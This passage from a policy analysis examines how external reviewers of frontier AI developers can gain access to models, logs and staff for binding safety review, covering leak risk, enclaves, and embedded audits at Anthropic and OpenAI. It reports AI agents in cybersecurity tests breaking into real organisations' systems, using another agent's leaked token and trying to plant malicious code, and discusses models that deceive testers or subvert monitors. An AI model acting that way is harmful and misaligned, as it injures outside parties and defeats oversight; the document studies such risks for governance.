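Their Access–Risk Matrix sets these risks against the types of access a reviewer might have. Some of their ratings are as follows:

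| What the reviewer can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | No rating | High | Medium |
| Training data | No rating | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | No rating | Medium | Medium | High |

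"High" means the threat would be significantly harder to carry out without that type of access. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings do not measure how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do, and adding them up would not give a total risk. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to change.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, because someone could tamper with the model. When a reviewer simulates a theft by retraining the model on the developer's servers, this risk is much lower if the developer provides a separate copy and deletes it afterwards, because no customer will use the altered version.

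The matrix has other limits for someone designing a binding review. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from outside reviews. They also focus more on human attackers and mistakes than on models that misbehave on their own. Within three months of publication, models had caused the most serious known incidents in outside testing.

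### Why the size of a secret matters

The time it takes to copy a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection. The weights of a model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill 744 gigabytes, or 5.952 trillion bits. Copying them at 10 megabits a second takes 595,200 seconds, or about 6.9 days. A page describing a training method has perhaps 3,000 characters and takes about 2.4 milliseconds to copy over the same connection, though someone could also memorise it and leak it without a connection.

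A developer can therefore protect weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, but this does not protect training methods. The developer has to set the limit deliberately, because ordinary connections are often much faster than 10 megabits a second. At one gigabit a second, a common speed in offices, the same copy takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Storing the model at two bytes per parameter doubles the time, and compressing it to half a byte per parameter halves it.

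A slow connection helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes. A developer that monitors outgoing traffic has a good chance of stopping a theft of weights if it has a week to act. The only technical way to protect a training method is to let fewer people learn it.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers and a government reviewer found that models under test had attacked people and organisations unconnected to the tests. These are the best-documented failures in outside testing, and none exposed a developer's secrets.

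Several of the cases involved Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet during tests with Irregular and broke into outside organisations. A setup error had left a connection open in exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

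The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, the model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software from the model ran on 15 outside computers. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

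*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. By then, the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), and the same outside partner had built all four tests.

Anthropic says it ran these tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or to customer data. The models had kept their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that accompany the public versions. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says either side could have caught the error by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs. It stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It has since promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check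 its suppliers more rigorously.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it.

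AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the behaviour, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems. AISI admits that it kept its old internet access policy for too long as models improved. It now grants access only for a specific reason, and it is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

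During the AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). The token revealed nothing about either company, but reviewers who test competing developers' models need to keep each model away from anything another model has left behind.

Irregular also told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it agrees terms with outside testers, including internet access, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it tests and will not restore it until it has a new way to contain them.

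These incidents are a reason for strict containment wherever anyone tests a model with its safeguards off, but they provide little evidence about whether reviewers keep secrets. A developer could reasonably cite them against outside reviewers, since an organisation that overlooks an open internet connection might also overlook a theft. Testing in-house would not have removed the danger, however. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

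### Stolen access and exposed data

A smaller group of incidents does involve restricted models or confidential information. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a Claude model that Anthropic had offered only to selected companies because it was so good at finding software flaws. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private chat group used the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and that one member's job at an outside contractor helped the group get in.

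Anthropic said it was investigating a report that users had gained access to Mythos through a supplier's computing environment, and that it had found no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The users reportedly asked Mythos only for harmless work, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. No one has reported any sign that they copied the weights. If they had asked for help with an attack, Anthropic could have ended their access but could not have taken back the model's answers.

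Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* connects the episode to an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Thieves allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, more than five times the size of the weights in the example above, so even a very large theft may succeed. The Mercor breach itself began with a supplier. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor, which suggests that a reviewer known for leaking would soon lose clients too.

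Contractors also expose material by accident. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that a company working for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone who found it, with guidance on which websites workers should use when helping to fine-tune Claude. Business Insider found no evidence of malicious use, but the folder held information about training, which developers guard closely.

METR's own security failures are more direct evidence than the Mythos case or these contractor breaches, neither of which involved a reviewer. In March 2026, someone stole a key that METR used for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over about three weeks. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive data had left the key on a machine outside METR's managed systems, and a fault exposed it to the internet. METR was slow to notice because its normal work produces heavy usage and many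 error messages, and because the developer had given it the credits free, so nobody was paying a bill. Three weeks is long enough to copy the 744-gigabyte model three times at 10 megabits a second.

In May, hackers began a sustained campaign against METR, which had received a tip that the hackers seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that was meant to hold only non-sensitive results but also held some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. The hackers had tried that part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or seen any private data.

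METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. Its outside security consultants confirmed its findings on the stolen key. METR told the AI company whose key was stolen about the theft and kept it informed. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of keys.

These two incidents confirm part of the secrecy objection, because criminals have now attacked a reviewer, possibly to reach the models it tests. They also show what thieves could take from such a reviewer. METR's list of sensitive material includes keys, transcripts and knowledge of training, but does not mention weights. A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes but can do nothing about information a thief has already read.

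### How reviewers compare with employees and cloud hosts

There is no well-known case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through a reviewer, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Few reviewers have ever held weights, and a developer might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. Hurel and colleagues point out that companies still publish little about their incidents.

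The closest case is from 2023, when Meta sent LLaMA, then a new language model, to approved outside researchers. Somebody soon posted the model's weights online. This was not a binding review, because the researchers had no say over the model's release, but it shows that approving each recipient was not enough to keep the weights secret.

Developers' own staff have also caused leaks. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres (Hurel and colleagues). *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public and, five days later, accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic confirmed that, in the October intrusion reported by AiSeek,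 the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, but said they did not reach source code or weights.

These cases do not show that an employee is more likely to leak than a reviewer. Developers have thousands of employees and only a few reviewers, so employees have had far more chances to leak. A fair comparison would count leaks per person among people with the same access for the same length of time, and nobody has published one.

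The comparison with cloud hosts rests mostly on reasoning. A developer that runs its models in another company's data centre already has to trust that company's staff, buildings and equipment with the weights. If a reviewer works on those same machines, the review adds a few users but no new place to steal the weights from. A developer that accepts this arrangement for commercial reasons cannot consistently say that weights must never leave its own premises. It can still object to a reviewer whose security is worse than the host's.

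### How much risk a few reviewers add

Suppose that 1,000 of a developer's employees know a secret and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of leaking it in a given year. The expected number of leaks that year is 1,000*p*. Adding six reviewers with the same chance raises it to 1,006*p*, an increase of 0.6 per cent. If each reviewer were five times as likely to leak as an employee, the six would add as much risk as 30 employees, an increase of 3 per cent. To double the expected number of leaks, each reviewer would have to be about 167 times as likely to leak as an employee.

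How much reviewers add to the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many insiders actually have the same access. Perhaps 1,000 employees know the launch date but only 50 know how the developer trained its latest model. Six reviewers who learn the training method would then raise the risk of it leaking by 12 per cent if each is as likely to leak it as an insider, or by 60 per cent if each is five times as likely. A developer that has kept a secret within a small team therefore has a stronger case against showing it to reviewers than one that has told half the company.

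The sum also counts every leak as equally harmful. A reviewer who goes on to work for a rival may do more damage with a training method than an employee who mentions it to a friend, which is why rules on conflicts of interest matter. But a reviewer may also find security faults that the developer then repairs. If those repairs made everyone 3 per cent less likely to leak, they would offset the 3 per cent that the reviewers added.

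The sum does not hold if reviewers keep copies on their own servers, because it assumes that reviewers work behind the same defences as everyone else. A second copy has its own administrators, backups, suppliers and network connections. An outside thief can choose whichever site is easier to break into, and the developer cannot monitor the reviewer's site as closely as its own. Even a careful organisation can lose track of where its secrets are, as METR did with the key on its researcher's machine.

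Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a 5 per cent chance of stealing them from a reviewer with weaker security. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6 per cent. That is nearly six times the risk with the developer alone, even if the reviewer employs few people. With three such reviewers, each holding a copy, the chance rises to about 15 per cent.

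Better security at the reviewer's site makes the increase smaller but cannot remove it. Even if the reviewer's site were as secure as the developer's, the second copy would nearly double the risk, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent. Reviewers who work on the developer's machines, in its offices or remotely, avoid this increase, and the developer can limit, monitor and close their accounts.

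## Giving reviewers access inside the developer's systems

When reviewers work on the developer's machines, there is no second copy of the weights to steal. But the reviewers then depend on accounts, tools and sometimes rooms that belong to the company they are judging. This dependence matters more when they can stop a release than when the company is free to ignore their findings, because a company whose release can be stopped has a reason to use its control over their access against them.

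### Forms of structured access

In the simplest form of access, the reviewer sends prompts over the internet, much as a customer does, and only the model's answers leave the developer's servers. The developer can log every prompt and answer.

Reviewers can find a good deal this way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had early access and later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit, then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have given an attacker control of whatever computer systems the agent could reach in that session. But reviewers with this access cannot tell whether a model that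 fails to do a task is unable to do it or is refusing.

Switching off the refusals and filters removes much of that doubt, though the reviewer still has to trust the developer that they are off. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the UK's AISI internal policy documents and versions of its models with some protections lifted. The two sides met weekly, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The developer's log is as complete as before, but some of the answers stored on the reviewer's computers may now be dangerous. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one way to contain them, which is to give each unreleased model an animal codename and let only the researchers on that evaluation prompt the model or read its answers.

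A developer can go further and let reviewers fine-tune the model or read its internal activity, using tools that run on the developer's servers. Reviewers have wanted this for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. In it, ARC said it would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. More recently, Apollo Research has argued that reviewers need to look inside the model because a deceptive model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and may never mention it in its written reasoning.

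The amount of data that leaves the developer's systems then depends on where the analysis runs. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 activations per token, and stores each activation in two bytes. One token produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. A transcript of a million tokens produces about 1.3 terabytes, which is more than the 744-gigabyte weights in the earlier example. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to protect the weights would therefore also stop a reviewer from exporting all the activations. If the reviewer's program runs on the developer's machines and sends out one four-byte score per token, the output for the same transcript is only 4 megabytes.

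The reviewer gives up some privacy in return. The developer can get hints about what worries the reviewer from a log of prompts, but can see it explicitly in the code of an analysis program. The reviewer is also limited to the methods the tools allow.

In a supervised room, the reviewer can read material that the developer would never send over a network. The closest public example is METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, with findings published in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and issued them devices that never left the premises.

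Under such terms, reviewers leave with only their memory and whatever report the developer agrees to release. The developer can log everything on the devices, and an escort can notice which page a reviewer keeps returning to. The reviewers work without their usual tools and cannot consult colleagues.

Reviewers also lose access when the visit ends. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organizations had not verified this. That would be a serious gap in a binding review, because a reviewer who permits a release on condition that the developer fixes a flaw has to be able to come back and check the fix.

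The deepest form of access is embedded work on company hardware. The reviewer has a company account for weeks or months, reads many of the documents that staff read, and can ask staff what the documents mean. The developer can log the reviewer's activity as it would an employee's. Much less data needs to leave the developer's systems than with an interface, but the reviewer learns far more confidential information, which can't be deleted from their memory. The reviewer may also come to depend on the goodwill of the staff they work with.

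Outsiders can learn a lot about a company without working there. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when new models were due for release. This approach suits a regulator who wants to compare companies, but METR relied on the information each company chose to give it.

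### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's October 2026 scheme sorts outside reviewers into tiers by level of access. According to Reuters, first-tier reviewers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier reviewers receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Third-tier reviewers also get access close to an employee's, and METR is the only reviewer in that tier so far.

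SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's access afterwards. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

Starting new reviewers on a narrow task is sensible because a developer can see how they handle a small secret before trusting them with a larger one. Under binding review, however, someone other than Anthropic would have to decide who moves up, because a developer facing a possible veto could keep a demanding reviewer in the first tier indefinitely.

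Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company is encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks that a model will not pursue the aims its developer intended.

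Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. According to the same article, the embedded team's work is kept from the rest of METR, even from researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

That wall reduces the number of people who could leak, but it also stops the six reviewers from getting help. A reviewer who finds something odd in a training log cannot show it to the METR colleague who knows most about such logs. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people are too few to audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal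 documents and to miss things. Anthropic compares the reviewers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Krell replies that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. How many reviewers are enough is a matter of judgement, but a developer that limits their number to protect secrets should expect the review to take longer.

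### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of November 16, 2026 divide the work by subject. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo did not announce a starting date. If all six work full time, they will spend roughly 500 person-days there. The Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 person-days on site, with three people there for six days.

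Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the checks on it or on its successors. In Mowshowitz's quotation from OpenAI's announcement, Apollo will assess four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks on the models do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
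4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

These are good questions to put to a developer, and the first is close to the second worked decision above. The first three concern claims that something did not happen. A single counterexample can refute such a claim, but only a wide search can support it. How widely Apollo can search depends on its terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways.

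| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Systems | Internal tools close to those of the company's own risk teams | Relevant code and training data, results of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, prompts to checkpoints, monitoring systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses the staff, and Apollo may suggest names |
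| What the developer may withhold | Customer data, privileged legal material and, unless Anthropic approves, architecture | Material it considers technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property, but not material that is merely unfavourable |

The last row matters most for a binding reviewer. Anthropic excludes certain kinds of material, so METR can tell in advance roughly what it will miss. OpenAI's exceptions are based on reasons for withholding material, and a reason such as "security risks" could apply to nearly anything. However, Apollo's agreement covers training data and the rewards from training runs, well beyond the summaries that Charnock and colleagues knew of in January.

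METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. METR will be working inside two rival companies, so each will care how well METR separates its teams.

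Transluce, another research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a regulator could hardly count it as a review, since Goodfire would be judging training it had helped to improve.

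### Whether OpenAI kept its September promise

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers said the November terms fell well short of it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by NPR, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She complained that the reviewers' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

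Tomek Korbak, another critic, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He wrote that embedded auditing only works if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, his departure illustrates how a review that relies on a few approved contacts can suddenly lose much of its inside knowledge.

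Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve each member of a review team and the staff they speak to. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

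OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It added that reviewers can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, an OpenAI executive, said the company was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

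The lack of standards is real and a fair reason to begin with a pilot. But it explains less than OpenAI suggests, because Anthropic had no standards either when it let METR in on broader terms a month earlier. "Employee-like" access is also vague unless the developer specifies which employees it means, since few employees of a large company can open everything. Anthropic chose its risk assessment teams as the comparison, and METR's proposal uses an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's arrangements fall short of METR's measure, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote.

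The critics' point about Slack is harder to judge. Staff often mention a worry to each other months before anyone writes a report about it, so a reviewer could find problems in their messages that nobody had listed. But the messages also mix safety matters with training methods, launch plans and private remarks about colleagues, which a developer cannot easily separate in advance. Opening the channels of the teams whose work is under review would be a reasonable compromise. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers access to all relevant data, logs and documents necessary for a truly independent review, even when a developer is trying to hide something. Apollo accepted less access for the pilot, and OpenAI allows it to explain those limits publicly.

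### What the developer learns from watching

Logging is the developer's main protection once a reviewer has access. It can reveal the use of a key stolen from a reviewer such as METR, or an unusually large data transfer.

But a developer can also use logs of a reviewer's searches to infer what the reviewer suspects. If the reviewer opens the same scoring program five times in one morning, the developer will guess that something is wrong with it. An honest developer might repair it early, which is one of the benefits of review, but a dishonest one could prepare the staff whom the reviewer is likely to interview, or claim to have lost related records. It would gain little by this in an advisory review, but might gain a great deal when a launch depends on the outcome.

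Even changes that a developer makes to its systems in good faith can complicate a review. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were testing it, so they assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21. A binding reviewer could similarly order the developer, before the review begins, to preserve the relevant models and records as they are on a set date. The developer could then keep improving its systems without destroying evidence about the old ones.

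Another remedy is to divide the logs. The developer's security team needs to know which account is active, from where, and how much data is moving, but it doesn't need to read the reviewer's questions. The system could send the text of searches and programs to an independent custodian, who would open it only if there were signs of a leak. This works well for weights but badly for training methods. Someone can copy a training method without moving enough data to set off a traffic alarm, and a developer that cannot read the searches may never notice.

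The custodian would protect the reviewer too. A reviewer working remotely has its own records. METR, for example, sends the logs from most of its platforms to a system that checks them for signs of unauthorised access to data. When a reviewer works on company hardware, only the company has the records. If the company accused an embedded reviewer of a leak, and did so a week before an expected refusal, the reviewer would have no independent records with which to dispute the accusation.

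Reviewers can also reveal less about what they suspect, for example by choosing records at random. The developer then learns which transcripts the reviewer read, but not what the reviewer was looking for. If 1 per cent of a developer's transcripts contain attempts to evade a monitor, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For something that happens once in 10,000 transcripts, the reviewer needs a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. Random sampling therefore works well for finding common faults but poorly for ruling out rare ones. It also fails if the developer leaves the worst transcripts out of the set, which is why the Hugging Face investigators compared their transcripts with a second record.

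Nobody can read 30,000 long transcripts, so the reviewer will need AI to do much of the reading. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that his AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. On company hardware, the reviewer may also have to use the company's own model, which could be the one under suspicion. The developer could avoid this by installing another company's freely available model on its servers and letting the reviewer control it. Confidential information would stay on the developer's systems, though such a model may be weaker than the developer's best.

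Private interviews raise a similar problem. METR has proposed that developers allow them, which would prevent a company representative from listening to the answers, but the developer would still know who was interviewed. A reviewer can hide an informant by interviewing everyone on a team, though many of those interviews would produce little useful information.

### Who decides what is in scope

A developer's control over scope threatens a binding review more than logging does, because a developer that chooses the evidence can prevent a veto without lying or altering any records. It could offer evidence from a period when little went wrong, provide an earlier model instead of the one that worries the reviewer, or choose staff who know only their own part of the work.

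OpenAI has promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. But the promise still allows it to withhold an embarrassing document that also contains a real trade secret, and someone who has not seen the document cannot tell whether the company's main reason was the secret or the embarrassment.

The regulator should set the review's questions, models and period. If the reviewer later justifies an addition, the developer should not be able to refuse it just because the original terms did not cover it.

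When a developer wants to withhold material because it is secret, it is usually better to change how reviewers access it. Reviewers can use the developer's computers to read material that is too sensitive for their own, and the supervised room for material that is too sensitive for an ordinary company account. Anthropic's exception for architecture already works a little like this, except that Anthropic decides when to apply it. In a binding review, an independent person with suitable technical knowledge could examine the disputed item and settle the dispute within a few days. That person could also leak the material, but one expert who reads a few disputed files adds less risk than a team that reads everything.

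Claims of "technical infeasibility" need a different check. OpenAI might be unable to extract certain records in time, and outsiders who have never seen its systems could not dispute such a claim, but an engineer embedded at the company could. This is one reason to give reviewers access to the systems where a developer keeps its records, as METR proposes.

If the developer still withholds something, the reviewer can refuse approval because of it only if the material would have helped expose a mistake that matters to the decision. Otherwise a cautious reviewer could always find a missing file to justify a refusal. A narrower approval may sometimes be enough. For example, a reviewer who has examined one model's internal use from March to June could approve only what they examined and leave later versions undecided.

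A binding arrangement could reverse OpenAI's rule on staff contacts. Reviewers could speak to anyone except people on a short exclusion list, such as company lawyers, and the developer would have to justify each name. Staff could still decline to discuss architecture or customers. The developer would face a greater risk of careless remarks, but it could reduce that risk by briefing staff on what to keep confidential, provided the reviewers see the briefing.

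Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule may be tolerable for publication, but a veto cannot work that way, because the developer could keep evidence out of the decision by declining to confirm it. If an engineer mentions that a training task rewarded cheating, a reviewer with a veto should be able to demand the task itself and base its decision on it.

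## Using secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A reviewer who works on the developer's machines usually has to trust the developer's claim about which model is running, and the developer can usually read the reviewer's questions. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs of inference can replace some of this trust with checks. A secure enclave is hardware that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. A cryptographic proof of inference lets someone confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer without seeing the model's weights.

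External evaluators have as much reason as developers to want secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' privacy.

### An enclave review, step by step

In July and August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tested a closed Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. It used questions from a private reserve belonging to MLCommons, a benchmark organisation. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google DeepMind's account of the exercise, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), calls it "double-blind" because the reviewers could not see the weights and Google could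 not see the questions.

Before anything runs, the two sides have to approve the programs that will handle their secrets. A dishonest program could send the weights to the reviewer or the questions to the developer, yet neither side may want to show the other its code. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the pilot's designers let each side redact parts of its code but restricted those parts to calling functions on an approved list, none of which could access the network. The reviewer could then approve code it could not read, knowing that the code could not send the reviewer's questions out.

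The developer then encrypts the weights, puts the encrypted file on the machine that will run the test, and keeps the key. A reviewer or an employee of the cloud host who copies the file cannot use it without that key.

Next, the machine starts the enclave. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and the hardware disables debugging tools that someone might use to watch a program run. The processor also produces a signed report of which software it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. The report contains a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the software changes at all. Both sides compare it with the hash of the software they approved, which protects them from an operator who loads something else.

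The first program to load is not secret, because the processor needs it unencrypted. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points to a workaround in which a small, non-confidential program loads first and then fetches the confidential code in encrypted form.

The developer releases its key only after the attestation check. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that then decrypts the weights only in the enclave's protected memory, where the host's administrators cannot reach them. The reviewer's questions need similar protection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a protocol in which the user's computer agrees on a fresh secret key with the enclave and then checks the attestation. The developer's other servers may pass the encrypted questions along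 but cannot read them. Without the attestation, the reviewer might be sending encrypted questions to a machine that the developer can read.

The tests then run, and only the agreed outputs leave the enclave, encrypted for their intended recipients. In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt its results. It graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the procedure (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

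The pilot fell short of this design in ways that would have mattered more if a release had depended on it. Google could not run the model entirely on open-source components, so some proprietary code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published design. AVERI's questions were therefore safe from Google's model developers only if Google's cloud business was honest. A developer facing a possible veto should not also host the enclave and attest to its integrity, so a binding review would need a neutral site.

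Even so, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 test in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI tried the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a public dataset. Google's model was confidential, but it was small enough to fit on one graphics processor. The pilot's designers say their next goal is encrypted clusters of several machines.

They put the extra computing cost below 5 per cent, citing Nvidia's measurements, and say that legal agreements and code review cost more. The legal and review costs should fall with repeated audits, because the same parties could reuse much of their paperwork. MINT Research reports that Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year from 2028.

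The procedure needs two changes for binding review. Nothing runs until both sides approve the code, so a developer could stall a test by objecting to the reviewer's program. A third party would have to settle such objections by a deadline. The procedure also hides the reviewer's questions, so the developer has no log to help it catch a reviewer misusing a model whose safeguards are off or collecting answers to train a copy. The enclave could cap the number of questions, and an independent custodian could hold the log, as with a reviewer's searches on company hardware.

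### Looking inside a model in an enclave

AVERI could see only Gemini's outputs. Some reviewers want to study a model's internal activity under the same protection. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for doing this with enclaves, limits on outgoing data and legal safeguards. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since tried it on a large model.

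McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) reported the demonstration in June, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in its success. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors and used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AISI, to copy out the model's activations as each layer ran. The proposed design would also let a reviewer alter activations and compute some gradients, while restricting and monitoring what leaves the enclave.

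Enclave protection added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time. This figure compares the same interpretability set-up with protection on and off, so it does not measure the slowdown relative to ordinary use of the model. The published results allow that comparison too:

| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
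| Slow mode, no interpretability tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Slow mode with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

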